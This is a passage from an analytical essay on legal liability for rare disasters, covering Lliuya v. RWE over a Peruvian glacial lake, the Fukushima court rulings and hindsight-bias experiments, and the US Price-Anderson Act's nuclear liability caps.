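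### One emitter among thousands

The trial court in Essen had dismissed the case in 2016 because the danger of a flood would remain even if RWE had never emitted anything. Lawyers call this reasoning the but-for test, under which a defendant caused a harm only if the harm would not have happened without the defendant's actions. In 2017 the judges in Hamm decided to hear evidence anyway, "to everyone's surprise", according to Baker McKenzie's *Germany milestone decision gives a tailwind to climate lawsuits against companies* (2025).

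They started from the chain of events Lliuya alleged. RWE's power stations release carbon dioxide, which mixes with everyone else's and warms the atmosphere. The glacier melts faster, the lake rises and the slopes above it become less stable. Ice or rock then falls into the lake and sends a wave over the dams or breaks them, and the water runs down the valley to his house.

The judges kept the but-for test but asked more narrowly whether the threat would exist in exactly its present form without RWE's emissions. If every fraction of a degree melts more ice, the danger would be slightly smaller without them. RWE's emissions would then be necessary to the present danger, though far too small to create it alone.

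Applied this loosely, the test would cover every motorist, so the judges relied on two limits, foreseeability and significance. On foreseeability, they held that a large energy company could have known from the mid-1960s that its emissions would help to melt glaciers, and they cited Charles Keeling's measurements of carbon dioxide and a White House report of 1965. On significance, they noted that no company on the list Lliuya used had caused more than 3.6 per cent of emissions, and that RWE ranked 23rd of 81. An average German emits 10.3 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, while RWE emitted about 16 million times as much in 2013. The judges thought this answered RWE's warning that everybody would sue everybody.

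The answer works for greenhouse gases because a few emitters are enormous. It would not help with a disaster caused by 10,000 factories of equal size. Each would be as significant as any other, so comparing them could not settle whether all or none should pay, and the judges set no minimum share that could settle it.

RWE also relied on a 1987 ruling in which the Federal Court of Justice rejected a forest owner's claim over acid rain. The judges in Hamm pointed out that he had sued the state, and that nobody could trace the damage to particular chimneys because the wind affected which fumes reached his trees. Carbon dioxide spreads through the whole atmosphere and has the same effect wherever it comes from, so its role in causing harm can be easier to prove than that of a local pollutant.

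The judges reached these conclusions by assuming Lliuya's account of the facts was true, which is how a German court checks whether a claim is worth hearing. They never heard evidence on how far RWE's emissions had affected the glacier, so *Das Ende der Verantwortungslosigkeit* (Klein and Peters, 2025), a paper on Germanwatch's site, overstates the ruling when it says the court adopted his causal chain. Morgan Lewis' *A German Court Goes Green* (2025) notes that the remarks on liability are not binding and may matter much less than supporters hope. Other judges will probably still read them, since an appeal court rarely spends some 50 pages on a question it could have skipped. The court did not allow a further appeal on points of law to the Federal Court of Justice, whose opinion would have carried far more weight.

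### Dividing a harm among its causes

Courts dealt with the problem of many contributors long before climate change. If two people set fires that merge and burn down a house, and either fire would have destroyed it alone, neither person is liable under the but-for test. Many courts therefore treat each fire as a cause. Greenhouse gases pose the opposite problem, because no emitter could have endangered Huaraz alone.

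The market-share rule that Huber criticised in the DES litigation applies when nobody knows whose product did the harm. The California Supreme Court adopted it in Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories (1980), for women who developed cancer years after their mothers had taken the drug in pregnancy. A manufacturer was exempt if it could prove that it had not made the pills the mother took. If 100 women each lost $1 million, a company that sold 20 per cent of the pills would pay $20 million, roughly what it would owe if every woman could identify the manufacturer. Market share thus substitutes for missing evidence about who harmed whom. Lliuya did not need that substitute, because on his account every emitter had contributed to the same danger.

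When several people cause a harm that can't be divided among them, a common rule lets the victim recover full damages from any one of them, who can then seek contributions from the others. This rule protects victims when some of those responsible have no money, but it would also have made RWE pay about 263 times its share. Lliuya instead asked for proportional liability, in which each contributor pays only its share.

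Proportional liability is fairer to defendants, but victims bear whatever they can't collect. In Barker v. Corus (2006), Britain's highest court applied it to claims by workers who had developed an asbestos cancer after several employers exposed them. The workers could not collect the shares owed by employers that had gone out of business. Parliament reversed the rule for that disease within months. If Lliuya had won, others would still have had to pay 99.62 per cent of the cost.

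Even so, a proportional claim recovers part of the cost. Under a strict but-for test, a court would ask whether the city would have been safe without one company's emissions. The answer would be no for RWE and every other emitter considered individually, so the people below the glacier would pay the full cost.

### A one per cent chance

The judges considered the danger to the house first, because without it the rest of the causal chain did not matter. They appointed two engineers, Katzenbach of Darmstadt and Hübl of Vienna, and travelled to Huaraz with them in 2022. According to The Climate Litigation Database's *Luciano Lliuya v. RWE AG*, the evidence indicated a chance of about 1 per cent that floodwater would reach the house in the next 30 years. Any water that did would be only a few centimetres deep and too slow to threaten the structure. The judges considered this danger too small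 to justify action.

If the risk is the same every year, the yearly chance p follows from

1 − (1 − p)³⁰ = 0.01,

which gives p = 0.0335 per cent, or about 1 in 3,000. A single flood in the 84 years between 1941 and the ruling would crudely suggest a 30 per cent chance over the next 30. The two figures need not conflict, because the old flood struck a lake without today's dams and siphons. If those works are why the risk is now so low, Peru's spending on safety has also weakened the case for making emitters share the cost.

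Lliuya's lawyer, Roda Verheyen, accused the experts of relying on the past and neglecting the effects of warming, according to the news report *Anden-Bauer gegen RWE* (2025). As permafrost thaws, the rock it holds together weakens. Lliuya's side wanted a "climate factor" to account for this, which Baker McKenzie reports would have raised the probability to 10 or even 20 per cent. His expert Wilfried Haeberli, a Zurich glaciologist, argued that the lake now reaches the foot of steep slopes, so the main danger is a large fall of rock and ice. He expected such a fall once every 100 to 1,000 years, or a 3 to 26 per cent chance over 30 years, though not every fall would flood the house. He thought that in the worst case more water would come down than in 1941.

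RWE's experts saw no sign of serious instability. The company added that large rockfalls require a geological weakness that develops over thousands of years, and that nobody had shown one above the lake. The judges sided with their own experts and did not think a climate factor was necessary. *Klimaklage gegen RWE*, a paper by the Bundestag's research service, mentions that a glacier buried a Swiss village hours after the judges announced their decision. That event is not evidence about the odds in Huaraz. Verheyen's objection is still sound in general, because a record from a colder century can understate a risk that grows with warming. Geologists would have to settle whether a factor of ten or twenty is right, and the judges could do little more than choose whom to believe.

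RWE's lawyer said that 1 per cent could never be enough and that Lliuya needed at least 50 per cent. This confuses how certain a judge must be about a risk with how large the risk must be. A court can be quite certain that a danger has a 1 per cent chance of happening. It must then decide whether 1 per cent is enough, which ought to depend on how much would be lost. The table multiplies each yearly chance by two different losses, €20,000 of water damage to one house and a €5 billion disaster. Both losses are invented, and the chance of water reaching Lliuya's house differs from the chance of losing the city.

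| Chance over 30 years | Chance per year | Average yearly loss if €20,000 is at stake | Average yearly loss if €5 billion is at stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 in 3,000 | €7 | €1.7 million |
| 10% | 1 in 285 | €70 | €18 million |
| 20% | 1 in 135 | €148 | €37 million |
| 50% | 1 in 44 | €457 | €114 million |

With a 50 per cent threshold, an owner could demand protection worth €457 a year but not protection worth €1.7 million. The Kalkar judges avoided this result by requiring the state to act on a lower probability when the consequences are worse. A civil court could read "sufficient probability" in the same way, but the usual wording of the test doesn't require it to.

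Lliuya would probably have lost under either reading. At a probability of 1 per cent, the expected damage from a few centimetres of water is a few euros a year. Even at 20 per cent, the expected damage is small unless the flood is much deeper than the court's experts predicted. Lliuya's side argued that it could be, so the depth mattered as much as the probability.

The more serious limitation is that under section 1004 the judges had to consider only the threat to Lliuya's own property, although the works he wanted would protect everyone in the path of a flood. For the same reason, the early-warning system did not count against him. He argued that it might save lives but could not save a house. If a flood would damage 10,000 houses slightly, each owner suing alone might lose even though the total loss justified the work. The owner of a house nearer the water would have a stronger case, and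 according to the Bundestag paper, Verheyen has said she may represent one of Lliuya's neighbours.

### Whether liability makes disasters less likely

Even a successful claim might do little good, or some harm. In *Litigating Catastrophe*, Leach (2022) compares American lawsuits over rising seas with those over wildfires. He concludes that the sea-level suits probably make society safer, but that some wildfire suits make it more fragile. He asks whether the government has failed to regulate the risk, whether the defendant is creating the risk or trying to reduce it, and whether the suit addresses the risk's underlying cause.

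San Francisco and Oakland sued five oil companies to make them pay for sea walls and other defences. The cities alleged that the companies were responsible for about 11 per cent of carbon dioxide from fossil fuels since the Industrial Revolution. Leach thinks these suits pass all his tests, because American climate regulation was piecemeal, the companies had helped to create the danger, and their products are its root cause. The suits were at an early stage when he wrote, so he was predicting their effects.

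The wildfire suits he objects to are against the US Forest Service. For much of the twentieth century, the agency put out fires as fast as it could, which let dead wood build up and made later fires worse. It now burns some areas deliberately. Federal law generally protects its decisions while it fights a wildfire, but courts have sometimes held it liable when a planned burn escaped. Officials who want to avoid lawsuits therefore have a reason to avoid planned burns and fight wildfires once they start.

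Suppose a planned burn prevents $2 million of wildfire damage on average but has a 1 per cent chance of escaping and destroying $50 million of homes. The public gains $1.5 million on average. An agency that must pay for escapes, and earns nothing from the houses it saves, expects to lose $500,000 and won't light the fire. If it never has to pay, it will light the fire but has no financial reason to hire a $100,000 crew that would halve the chance of an escape, even though the crew would prevent $250,000 of damage on average.

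In theory, a negligence rule solves both problems, because an agency that hires the crew owes nothing if the fire escapes anyway. Leach replies that courts make mistakes and that officials know their staff won't follow every rule. He cites studies of private landowners, who carried out fewer planned burns where they faced more liability. But those landowners also had fewer escaped fires, which suggests liability made some of them more careful. He knows of no such study of the Forest Service. His conclusion that even a little overdeterrence is probably too much therefore goes beyond his evidence.

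By Leach's tests, Lliuya's suit looks mostly useful. RWE helped to create the risk, and its emissions are part of the root cause. Whether regulation already deals with the risk is less clear. Germany has had an emissions trading law since 2004 and RWE complied with it, but that law does nothing to drain a lake in Peru. The deterrent effect would be slight, because a payment cannot undo emissions from 1965 and would be only €19,000, or 0.38 per cent of €5 million. RWE would have a reason to burn less coal only if it expected thousands of similar claims. It warned of that prospect when it said that civil liability would have "unforeseeable consequences" for German industry (RWE, 2025).

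RWE argued that the lake's owner was the proper defendant, because the danger came from the lake and its owner had the duty to make it safe. The judges replied that Lliuya could choose which of those responsible to sue. Leach would presumably be wary of a suit against the Peruvian authorities, since they built the dams and siphons. But the effect of such a suit would depend on what the authorities were liable for. If they were liable only when their own works failed, they would have a reason to build less, whereas if they were liable for any flood from the lake, they would have a reason to keep lowering the water, because they would have to pay for a flood even if they had built nothing.

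## Fukushima: judging decisions about a rare tsunami afterwards

On 11 March 2011, a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power station in Japan, and three of its reactors melted down. Unlike the judges in Hamm, who had to estimate the chance of a flood that had not happened, Japanese judges had to decide after the disaster how seriously the plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), its executives and the government should have taken a forecast published nine years before the tsunami. Courts that read largely the same documents reached opposite conclusions, and by mid-2025 higher courts had cleared both the state and the executives.

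### What TEPCO and the government knew

The main buildings of reactors 1 to 4 stood 10 metres above sea level. When the government licensed the plant, its designers had allowed for a tsunami of 3.1 metres. They put the emergency generators and switchgear on the ground floor and in the basement, so a flood could cut off the power needed to cool the reactors if the grid failed.

In July 2002 a government committee of earthquake experts published a long-term assessment of the Japan Trench, which runs along the country's Pacific coast. It warned that an earthquake like the one that caused a great tsunami in 1896 could happen anywhere along the trench, including off Fukushima, where none had been recorded. It put the chance of such an earthquake somewhere along the trench at about 20 per cent within 30 years and 30 per cent within 50, according to the Supreme Court of Japan's *2021(Ju)342* (2022).

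These percentages came from very little data. The committee counted three such earthquakes, in 1611, 1677 and 1896, and assumed that they strike at random. Three in roughly 400 years gives a 30-year chance of

1 − e^(−30 × 3/400) ≈ 0.20.

Some seismologists doubted that the first two belonged on the list. If only the third is counted, the same method gives 7 per cent. The Tokyo High Court later found that disaster officials in the Cabinet Office would have preferred the committee not to publish at all. They doubted that anyone could justify large investments on such evidence, and got a warning added to the preface about the limited data. In 2003 the committee's parent body graded its own forecast C, the third of four grades, for both the location and the probability of the earthquake.

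In February 2002 a panel of the Japan Society of Civil Engineers, whose members included power company staff, had published a rival method of calculating tsunami heights that assumed no such earthquake off Fukushima. That August, when the nuclear regulator asked about the committee's warning, TEPCO relied on the panel's method. The company consulted one committee member, who had disagreed with the warning, and the regulator accepted the company's answer.

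The question came up again in 2006, when the regulator told power companies to check their plants against new earthquake guidelines. These required protection even against an extremely rare tsunami if it might occur during a plant's life. TEPCO asked an affiliated company to apply the engineers' method to the committee's earthquake. The results, which TEPCO received in spring 2008, showed that the water could reach 15.7 metres at the southern end of the site and stand up to 2.6 metres deep around the buildings of reactor 4.

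On 10 June 2008 TEPCO's engineers spent over an hour and a half explaining the tsunami forecast to Sakae Muto, the deputy head of the nuclear division. They said a wall would have to rise 10 metres above ground that was already 10 metres above sea level, though an offshore breakwater could reduce the wall's height to about 3 metres. One engineer admitted that the forecast had no clear basis, but said that it could not be ruled out scientifically and that the experts reviewing the plant would insist on using it. In a 2004 survey, seismologists had leaned 60 to 40 towards the committee's view. The engineers' slides also mentioned a "risk" in showing the calculation to outside experts.

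Muto asked for more information and then chose to have the Society of Civil Engineers study the forecast. TEPCO would build whatever defences the study called for, and kept the reactors running in the meantime. It gave the regulator the 15.7-metre estimate on 7 March 2011, four days before the tsunami.

Whether the delay looks reckless or reasonable depends on which probability one uses. A contractor told TEPCO in 2004 that a 10-metre tsunami at reactor 4 had a chance of slightly under 1 in 100,000 a year. Multiplying that by the ¥13.3 trillion of losses that a court later counted gives an expected loss of about ¥130 million a year, hardly enough to justify a seawall. If the committee was right, and a quarter of the earthquakes it forecast would flood the plant, the chance was about 1 in 530 a year and the expected loss ¥25 billion. The contractor's method was experimental and gave the committee's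 view only half weight, but the halving explains only a small part of the nearly 200-fold difference. Nobody could therefore use the Hand formula to judge whether TEPCO had been careless without first deciding which forecast to believe.

### Four rulings on the same forecast

The 2011 earthquake released over 20 times as much energy as the one the committee had described, and the tsunami left water up to 5.5 metres deep around the buildings. No resident was reported to have died of radiation exposure, but dozens of hospital patients died during the evacuation, and a very large number of people lost their homes and jobs.

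Japanese law makes the operator of a nuclear plant liable even without fault. But residents had to prove fault to recover from the state as well, shareholders had to prove it to make the directors repay the company, and prosecutors had to prove it to convict the directors. In each case the parties argued over foreseeability, meaning whether the defendant could have anticipated the harm well enough to have a duty to prevent it, and over whether a precaution would have worked.

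| Ruling | Was the tsunami foreseeable? | Was the 2002 forecast reliable enough? | Would precautions have worked? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supreme Court on the state, June 2022 | Left open | Accepted TEPCO's estimate as reasonable | Probably not, because the sea would have passed the wall |
| Tokyo District Court on the directors, July 2022 | Yes | Yes, directors had to act on it | Very probably, if directors had acted in time |
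| Supreme Court on criminal charges, March 2025 | Not as a "realistic possibility" | No | Considered only a shutdown |
| Tokyo High Court on the directors, June 2025 | No | Not enough to require immediate action | Reversed because the tsunami was not foreseeable |

### The state and the wall it never ordered

More than 12,000 people had joined about 30 suits against the state and TEPCO by 2022. Lower courts had ruled in 23 of these, with 12 blaming both defendants and 11 ordering only TEPCO to pay, according to Nuclear Engineering International. The Supreme Court then ruled for the state by three votes to one.

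Under the State Redress Act, officials' failure to use a regulatory power is illegal only if it is "extremely unreasonable". The majority didn't decide whether the minister's failure met that test. They concluded that if the minister had ordered TEPCO to act on the forecast, TEPCO would have built a seawall against the tsunami it had calculated. That wall would have been strongest to the southeast, where the calculation showed water coming over. In 2011 the sea also came in from the east. The majority thought the wall would probably have failed, so the minister's failure to order action had not caused the accident.

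Justice Mamoru Miura dissented and would have required an order by about July 2003. Because a seawall takes years to build, TEPCO would have needed something quicker in the meantime, such as watertight doors for the rooms housing emergency power equipment. The buildings' outer walls withstood the real tsunami, and the water got in through doors and other openings. The majority answered that Japanese nuclear plants relied on keeping the whole site dry, and that hardly anyone before the accident had proposed waterproof rooms as a second defence. Justice Hiroyuki Kanno compared finding fault over the lack of such rooms to blaming a hospital for lacking equipment that no other hospital had.

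Kanno's comparison is fair when an industry has considered a precaution and found it unnecessary. Miura argued that the nuclear industry had not considered it, because TEPCO and the regulator had neglected the forecast that would have made them do so. If judges measure a company only against its industry's habits, companies that all ignore a danger protect one another from liability. Learned Hand refused to treat industry habits as decisive in the 1932 case *The T.J. Hooper*, holding tug owners liable for having no working radios although most tugs had none. Miura's view also fits the Japanese guidelines better, since they covered extremely rare tsunamis. Still, he had to assume that doors designed for 2.6 metres of water, plus a safety margin, would have held against 5.5 metres.

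Under the majority's reasoning, a regulator that ignores a forecast escapes liability if the disaster turns out to be much worse than forecast. Justice Koichi Kusano, who voted with the majority, saw this problem and considered what the smaller, predicted tsunami would have done to the unprotected plant. He found that it would have knocked out emergency power to every reactor except the sixth, but that the grid would probably have kept working and prevented a meltdown. So on his account, an order would have made no difference with either the predicted tsunami or the actual one.

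Kusano conceded that this depended on luck. Reactor 3, for instance, happened to be drawing its outside power through reactor 2 that day. He also wrote that such reliance on chance could be a strong reason to find that the state had breached its duty. His analysis explains why the state did not have to pay, but it gives no reason to think the plant was safe enough.

Later courts followed the majority. In January 2024 the Tokyo High Court held that the state was not liable whether or not the tsunami had been foreseeable, according to a summary from Japan's Ministry of Justice, *福島第一原発事故損害賠償請求控訴、同附帯控訴事件*. The Supreme Court made that judgment and seven others final on 22 January 2026. The eight cases involved about 1,900 people on appeal, according to figures in the science ministry's list, *前回審査会（第 69回）以降に判決のあった訴訟について* (MEXT, 2026).

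### The executives and the choice of precaution

Prosecutors twice declined to charge TEPCO's managers. A citizens' panel overruled them, and in February 2016 lawyers acting as prosecutors indicted Muto, his fellow vice president Ichiro Takekuro and the former chairman, Tsunehisa Katsumata (The Japan Times, 2025). The charge was professional negligence causing 44 deaths, all connected with the evacuation, and 13 injuries. "It is difficult to deal with issues that are uncertain and obscure," Takekuro told the court, according to DW's *Japan clears executives in Fukushima disaster case*. The trial court acquitted all three in 2019, and an appeal court agreed in 2023. Katsumata died in October 2024, and the Supreme Court upheld the other two acquittals in March 2025.

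The prosecution's choice of precaution largely decided the case. Prosecutors had to argue that the executives should have shut the plant down until its tsunami defences were complete, because they did not try to prove that a seawall or watertight doors would have been ready in time. In Japanese courts, the more drastic the precaution, the more foreseeable the danger must have been. A shutdown was drastic because TEPCO had a legal duty to supply electricity and its two Fukushima plants had generated the equivalent of about 23 per cent of its area's demand. The judges therefore held that only a "realistic possibility" of a tsunami above 10 metres could require one.

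They did not find one, according to the Supreme Court of Japan's *業務上過失致死傷被告事件* (2025). The committee had given no positive evidence that such earthquakes could happen everywhere along the trench, and its parent body had given the forecast a low grade. Neither nuclear regulators nor local disaster planners had fully adopted it. The prosecution also had to prove its case beyond reasonable doubt.

In *東電原発事故刑事上告審決定*, the criminal law scholar Maeda (2025) finds the result unsurprising. Japanese judges have long weighed the value of an activity and the gravity of the possible harm against how foreseeable the harm was and how much care the public expects. They rejected the prosecution's argument that a nuclear operator must respond to any serious worry. They had been similarly strict about foreseeability after a train derailed on a curve near Osaka in 2005, killing 106 people. They cleared the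 railway's president because he had no reason to single out that curve from many others. Maeda adds that a civil court can reasonably reach another conclusion on the same evidence because it is not deciding whether to punish.

The Tokyo District Court had done so in July 2022. TEPCO's shareholders had sued five former directors on the company's behalf, and the judges ordered four of them to pay TEPCO ¥13.321 trillion, about $94 billion at the time. *Japan court holds utility execs liable for Fukushima crisis* (Yamaguchi, 2022) reports the court's finding that the directors had known the risks and could have prevented the disaster by taking the available science more seriously. The judges mainly had watertight doors and walls in mind. These cost much less than a shutdown, so a less certain forecast could justify them. The fifth director was not held liable because his failure to act began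 only in July 2010, when it was too late for any work to be likely to prevent the accident.

The Tokyo High Court reversed the award on 6 June 2025. It agreed that a nuclear company must guard against even a very unlikely severe accident. But it held that directors breach their personal duty only if a tsunami is foreseeable enough to require action, given the scale of the possible harm, the need for electricity and what was known at the time. It ruled that the forecast was not "pressing data" requiring immediate measures, according to MarketBeat's *Japanese court rejects damage claims against utility executives over Fukushima disaster* (2025). The shareholders said they would appeal to the Supreme Court.

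The two courts disagreed mainly about what the lack of certainty meant. The District Court considered a warning from an official body of experts enough reason to start protecting the plant. The High Court gave more weight to the Cabinet Office's objections and the C grade, which showed how many informed people had doubts. Miura had argued in 2022 that a C instead meant the experts had little data, as will always be the case for a rule about extremely rare events. His argument is the stronger one for a licensing rule, but it is weaker against individuals, because a director who must respond to every C-grade warning could face ruin for any of dozens of decisions.

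Kusano proposed a way round this difficulty in a separate opinion in the criminal case. He thought the executives' most urgent duty was to report the 15.7-metre estimate, which they kept from the state for over two years and ten months. The regulator could then have ordered defences. Reactors had to stop for inspection at least every 13 months, and Kusano reasoned that they could not have restarted until those defences were finished. All four might therefore have been idle when the tsunami came. Prosecutors had not charged a failure to report, so the court could not convict anyone of it. Reporting is a much smaller burden than a shutdown and requires nobody to believe the forecast. But it would have helped only if the regulator had been more demanding than it was in August 2002.

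### Who paid

No director could have paid ¥13 trillion. When Katsumata died, his wife and all but one of his children renounced their inheritance. The remaining child accepted it with liability limited to the value of the estate. The award would have ruined the directors financially and made almost no difference to TEPCO. That is some reason to doubt that raising it from ¥10 billion to ¥13 trillion would make any director more careful.

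TEPCO could not have paid its own debts either. The law sets no cap on what an operator owes, but it required TEPCO to hold ¥120 billion of insurance or similar cover for each site. By September 2021 the company had agreed to pay victims ¥7.08 trillion, 59 times that sum. The government set up a corporation to support TEPCO, which had provided about ¥10 trillion by the 2022 ruling. Under a plan approved in January 2026, compensation is projected to reach ¥13.67 trillion, according to Japan IR's *Certification of Revision of the Fifth Comprehensive Special Business Plan* (2026), whereas the stock market valued all of TEPCO at about ¥1 trillion that April. The support continued in November 2026, when TEPCO announced another payment on the 25th, according to its list of disclosures. TEPCO pays the corporation a special charge, which had come to ¥780 billion by March 2024.

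Kanno defended this arrangement even as he rejected the claims against the state. He wrote that because nuclear power was national policy, the state should carry the largest share of the cost of a major accident, whether or not it was negligent, and spread it among the people who used the electricity. This pays victims without a decade of argument about a forecast, but a company that expects the state to cover most of its losses has less reason to build a seawall.

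### Hindsight in the laboratory

Many of the defendants' arguments were, in effect, that the tsunami looked predictable only because it had happened. Psychologists call this error hindsight bias. People who know how something turned out overestimate how likely that outcome was beforehand, and usually cannot correct for this when asked.

Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, tested the effect on a decision about flood precautions. They gave 76 Stanford undergraduates a half-hour recording with slides about a new drawbridge in Duluth. In winter, ice or a loose boat might jam under the bridge and flood the properties upstream. An operator who could raise the bridge would cost $100,000 a year, and a flood would do $1 million of damage. They told the students to apply the Hand formula, under which the operator was worth hiring only if the yearly chance of a flood was above 10 per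 cent.

One group heard the evidence as a planning hearing, before the city had decided whether to have an operator. The others heard it as a trial, after the city had gone without one and a flood had damaged a bakery. The judge also warned some of the trial group about hindsight and asked them to imagine how events might have turned out differently.

| Group | Students | Thought the city should hire, or should have hired, the operator |
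|---|---|---|
| Before the decision | 25 | 24% |
| After the flood | 26 | 58% |
| After the flood, with a warning about hindsight | 25 | 56% |

More than half of the students at the trial condemned a decision that three-quarters of those at the hearing would have made. The warning had no measurable effect. The evidence also slightly favoured the city. The river had reached dangerous levels in five of the previous 60 years, or about 8 per cent, and a flood would also have required a jam.

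Explanations other than hindsight bias are possible. Kamin and Rachlinski point out that people may underestimate whatever has not yet happened, in which case the students at the hearing were the ones who erred. The trial was also about blame in a way the hearing was not, and the researchers left out the usual instruction that the plaintiff must prove the case.

*Hindsight Evidence*, an article in the *Columbia Law Review*, argues that an accident can also be evidence about the earlier risk. Suppose two forecasts seem equally credible, one giving a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 and the other 1 in 100,000. If the disaster happens within 40 years, the first forecast becomes about 98 times as likely to be right as the second. A judge may use this to estimate how dangerous a plant was, but not to decide what its directors had reason to believe beforehand. At Fukushima even the first use is doubtful,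 because the earthquake was not the kind the committee had predicted.

### Whether it pays to study a remote danger

Kip Viscusi, the economist who wrote with Zeckhauser about catastrophic risks, tested how jurors treat a firm that has studied a danger and accepted it. In an experiment published in 2000, he gave nearly 500 people eligible for jury service versions of a case about deaths from a car defect. In some versions, the manufacturer had weighed the cost of a safer design against the lives it would save and decided against it. The mock jurors tended to punish the company for making the calculation. Using a higher value for each life did not protect the company and could even raise the damages, although a company that values lives more highly will spend more on safety.

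If real jurors behave like this, a firm may prefer not to study a danger. Suppose an accident would cost $1 billion and has a 1 in 100 chance of happening, and the only known precaution costs $20 million. The precaution would prevent an average loss of $10 million, so the firm rightly declines it. If a jury would hold an ignorant firm liable 25 per cent of the time and a firm that had done this calculation 60 per cent of the time, the calculation raises the firm's expected damages from $2.5 million to $6 million. The firm will skip even a free study unless it has a good chance of discovering a cheaper precaution. Under strict liability, the firm expects to pay $10 million whether or not it studies the danger.

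TEPCO was strictly liable and still put off acting, perhaps because its possible losses were many times what it could pay. Its managers also had the incentives that Gillette and Krier described, since a seawall would have cost money during their careers and probably never have been needed. The calculation they commissioned in 2008 became the main evidence against them, and a company that had never asked for one might have been harder to sue. Kusano suggested a duty to report such results. Adding a duty to study the danger would address this problem more directly than larger damages, because the company could no longer protect itself by staying ignorant.

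These experiments are a weak guide to what happened in Japan. Kamin and Rachlinski's students decided alone, whereas jurors deliberate. Professional judges heard all the Fukushima cases and had to give written reasons. Other experiments suggest that judges are less prone to hindsight bias than jurors, though not free of it. The students also considered a danger of around 10 per cent a year, with an agreed loss and an exact threshold, while the Japanese judges had no threshold and rival forecasts that differed by a factor of more than a hundred. The final rulings on the state and on the criminal charges favoured the defendants, which hindsight bias alone would not explain. Strict legal tests may have offset the bias, or the judges may have avoided it, and an experiment with students cannot show which.

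## The Price-Anderson Act: liability larger than any company can pay

TEPCO had unlimited liability for the Fukushima accident but limited money to pay it. The economist Steven Shavell analysed this mismatch in a 1986 article, *The Judgment Proof Problem*. Like the quiet plant's owner, a judgment-proof firm, which cannot pay all the damages it might owe, has too little reason to be careful, too much reason to take up dangerous work and little reason to buy insurance.

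Suppose a firm has assets of $1 billion and a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an accident that would do $100 billion of damage. On average it does $10 million of harm a year. A second cooling system would cost $2 million a year and halve the chance of an accident, preventing $5 million of harm a year on average, so the system would be worth installing for society as a whole. But the firm can lose only its $1 billion, so its own average loss is $100,000 a year. The cooling system would save it only $50,000 a year, so it will not buy the system. It will not voluntarily buy full insurance either, because that would cost at least $10 million a year.

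A negligence rule can do slightly better than strict liability. Suppose a cheaper device also halves the risk, costs $80,000 a year, and is all a court would require. Under strict liability the firm wouldn't buy it, because it would save only $50,000. Under negligence the firm would buy it, because a firm that meets the court's standard owes nothing and so saves the full $100,000. But neither rule can make the firm spend more than $100,000 a year.

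Compulsory insurance could give the firm a reason to install the cooling system. If the firm had to insure the whole $100 billion, and the insurer could check whether the system was installed, installing it would cut a fair premium from $10 million to $5 million. If the insurer couldn't check, the premium would be the same either way, and the firm would have even less reason to be careful than without insurance, a problem economists call moral hazard. But in 1957 no insurer would sell American reactor builders nearly enough cover.

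### How the Act works

Congress opened nuclear power to private companies in 1954. Three years later, a government study estimated that the worst accident at a fairly small reactor could kill 3,400 people, injure 43,000 and cause $7 billion in property damage, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *Judges as Statesmen* (1978). Insurers offered at most $60 million of cover per plant, less than 1 per cent of that damage. Companies told Congress they would not build reactors without a limit on their liability.

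The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 capped the total that victims of a nuclear accident could recover at $560 million. Plant owners bought private insurance, and the federal government promised to pay the next $500 million. Congress expected the industry to need this help for ten years. When it extended the Act in 1966, it made owners give up most of their legal defences against claims over a major release of radiation, so victims would not have to prove negligence. In 1975 it required the owners of all large reactors to contribute to a shared pool if an accident exhausts the insurance at one plant. These payments are called retrospective premiums because they fall due only after an accident.

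| Who pays for an accident at a large reactor | 1957 | 1978 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private insurers | $60 million | $140 million | $500 million |
| All reactor owners, through the pool | nothing | $315 million | $15.8 billion |
| Federal government, by prior promise | $500 million | $105 million | nothing |
| Ceiling | $560 million | $560 million | $16.3 billion |

The 2025 amounts come from the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025). The owners of 95 reactors each owe up to $158 million per reactor for each accident, plus a 5 per cent surcharge if the claims require it. They pay at most $24.7 million per reactor in any year, so the full $165.9 million takes almost seven years to arrive. At 5 per cent interest, with the first payment due after a year, that amount is worth about $138 million on the day of the accident. Victims can receive no more than 15 per cent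 of the money until a court approves a plan for sharing it out, which keeps some back for people whose cancers appear later.

If damages exceed the liability ceiling, the Act commits Congress to take "whatever action" it considers necessary to protect the public. The Act does not specify how much Congress will pay or where the money will come from. American property insurance, including ordinary home insurance, excludes nuclear accidents.

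In 2024 Congress extended the Act by 40 years, to the end of 2065. The expiry date affects only new reactors, since existing ones keep their protection for as long as they run. For reactors below 100 megawatts, the ceiling has been $560 million since 1957, although prices have risen more than tenfold. Their owners are not part of the pool, and the government pays whatever their insurance doesn't cover, up to the ceiling.

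Japanese lenders are worried about liability for a meltdown under a $40 billion plan for small reactors in Tennessee and Alabama, according to *US and Japan clash over meltdown liability in $40bn nuclear power deal* (2026), a Financial Times report reposted by nuclear-news. Plant owners take on all liability to the public, which should protect suppliers and lenders. American officials had told the lenders that they would not be liable, but had not put it in writing.

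### Warm lakes and a constitutional challenge

In 1973 an environmental group, a labour organisation and 40 people living near two planned nuclear plants in the Carolinas sued the builder, Duke Power, and the federal regulator. They argued that the Act's limit on liability was unconstitutional because it would take away most of their right to compensation after a disaster.

The plaintiffs needed standing, and no disaster had happened, but the plants would warm two nearby lakes and release small amounts of radiation in normal operation. The plaintiffs argued that Duke could not finish or run the plants without the liability ceiling, so the ceiling would cause the warming. Much of their evidence came from industry executives, who had told Congress in the 1950s and again in 1975 that they badly needed protection. After four days of hearings, the trial judge accepted this argument and struck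 down the ceiling.

In Duke Power v. Carolina Environmental Study Group (1978), the Supreme Court agreed that the neighbours had standing but upheld the Act. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that the effect on the lakes was enough for standing, so the Court did not need to decide whether people could sue over the risk of an accident or their fear of one. Justice Potter Stewart replied that an interest in "the local water temperature" did not give anyone a right to challenge a law about compensation for a nuclear disaster. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote, "We are not statesmen; we are judges," because he thought the majority was giving legal advice to the country.

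Stewart had a point, because the majority's reasoning would not have allowed a suit by someone who lived too far away to use the lakes but close enough to die in a meltdown. The Court avoided the calculations that later troubled the judges in the methyl bromide case only because the plants would also do minor but certain harm. The quiet plant's neighbours could not sue on this basis if their plant did no such harm. Even if it warmed a lake, they would have to show that the law they were challenging had made the plant possible.

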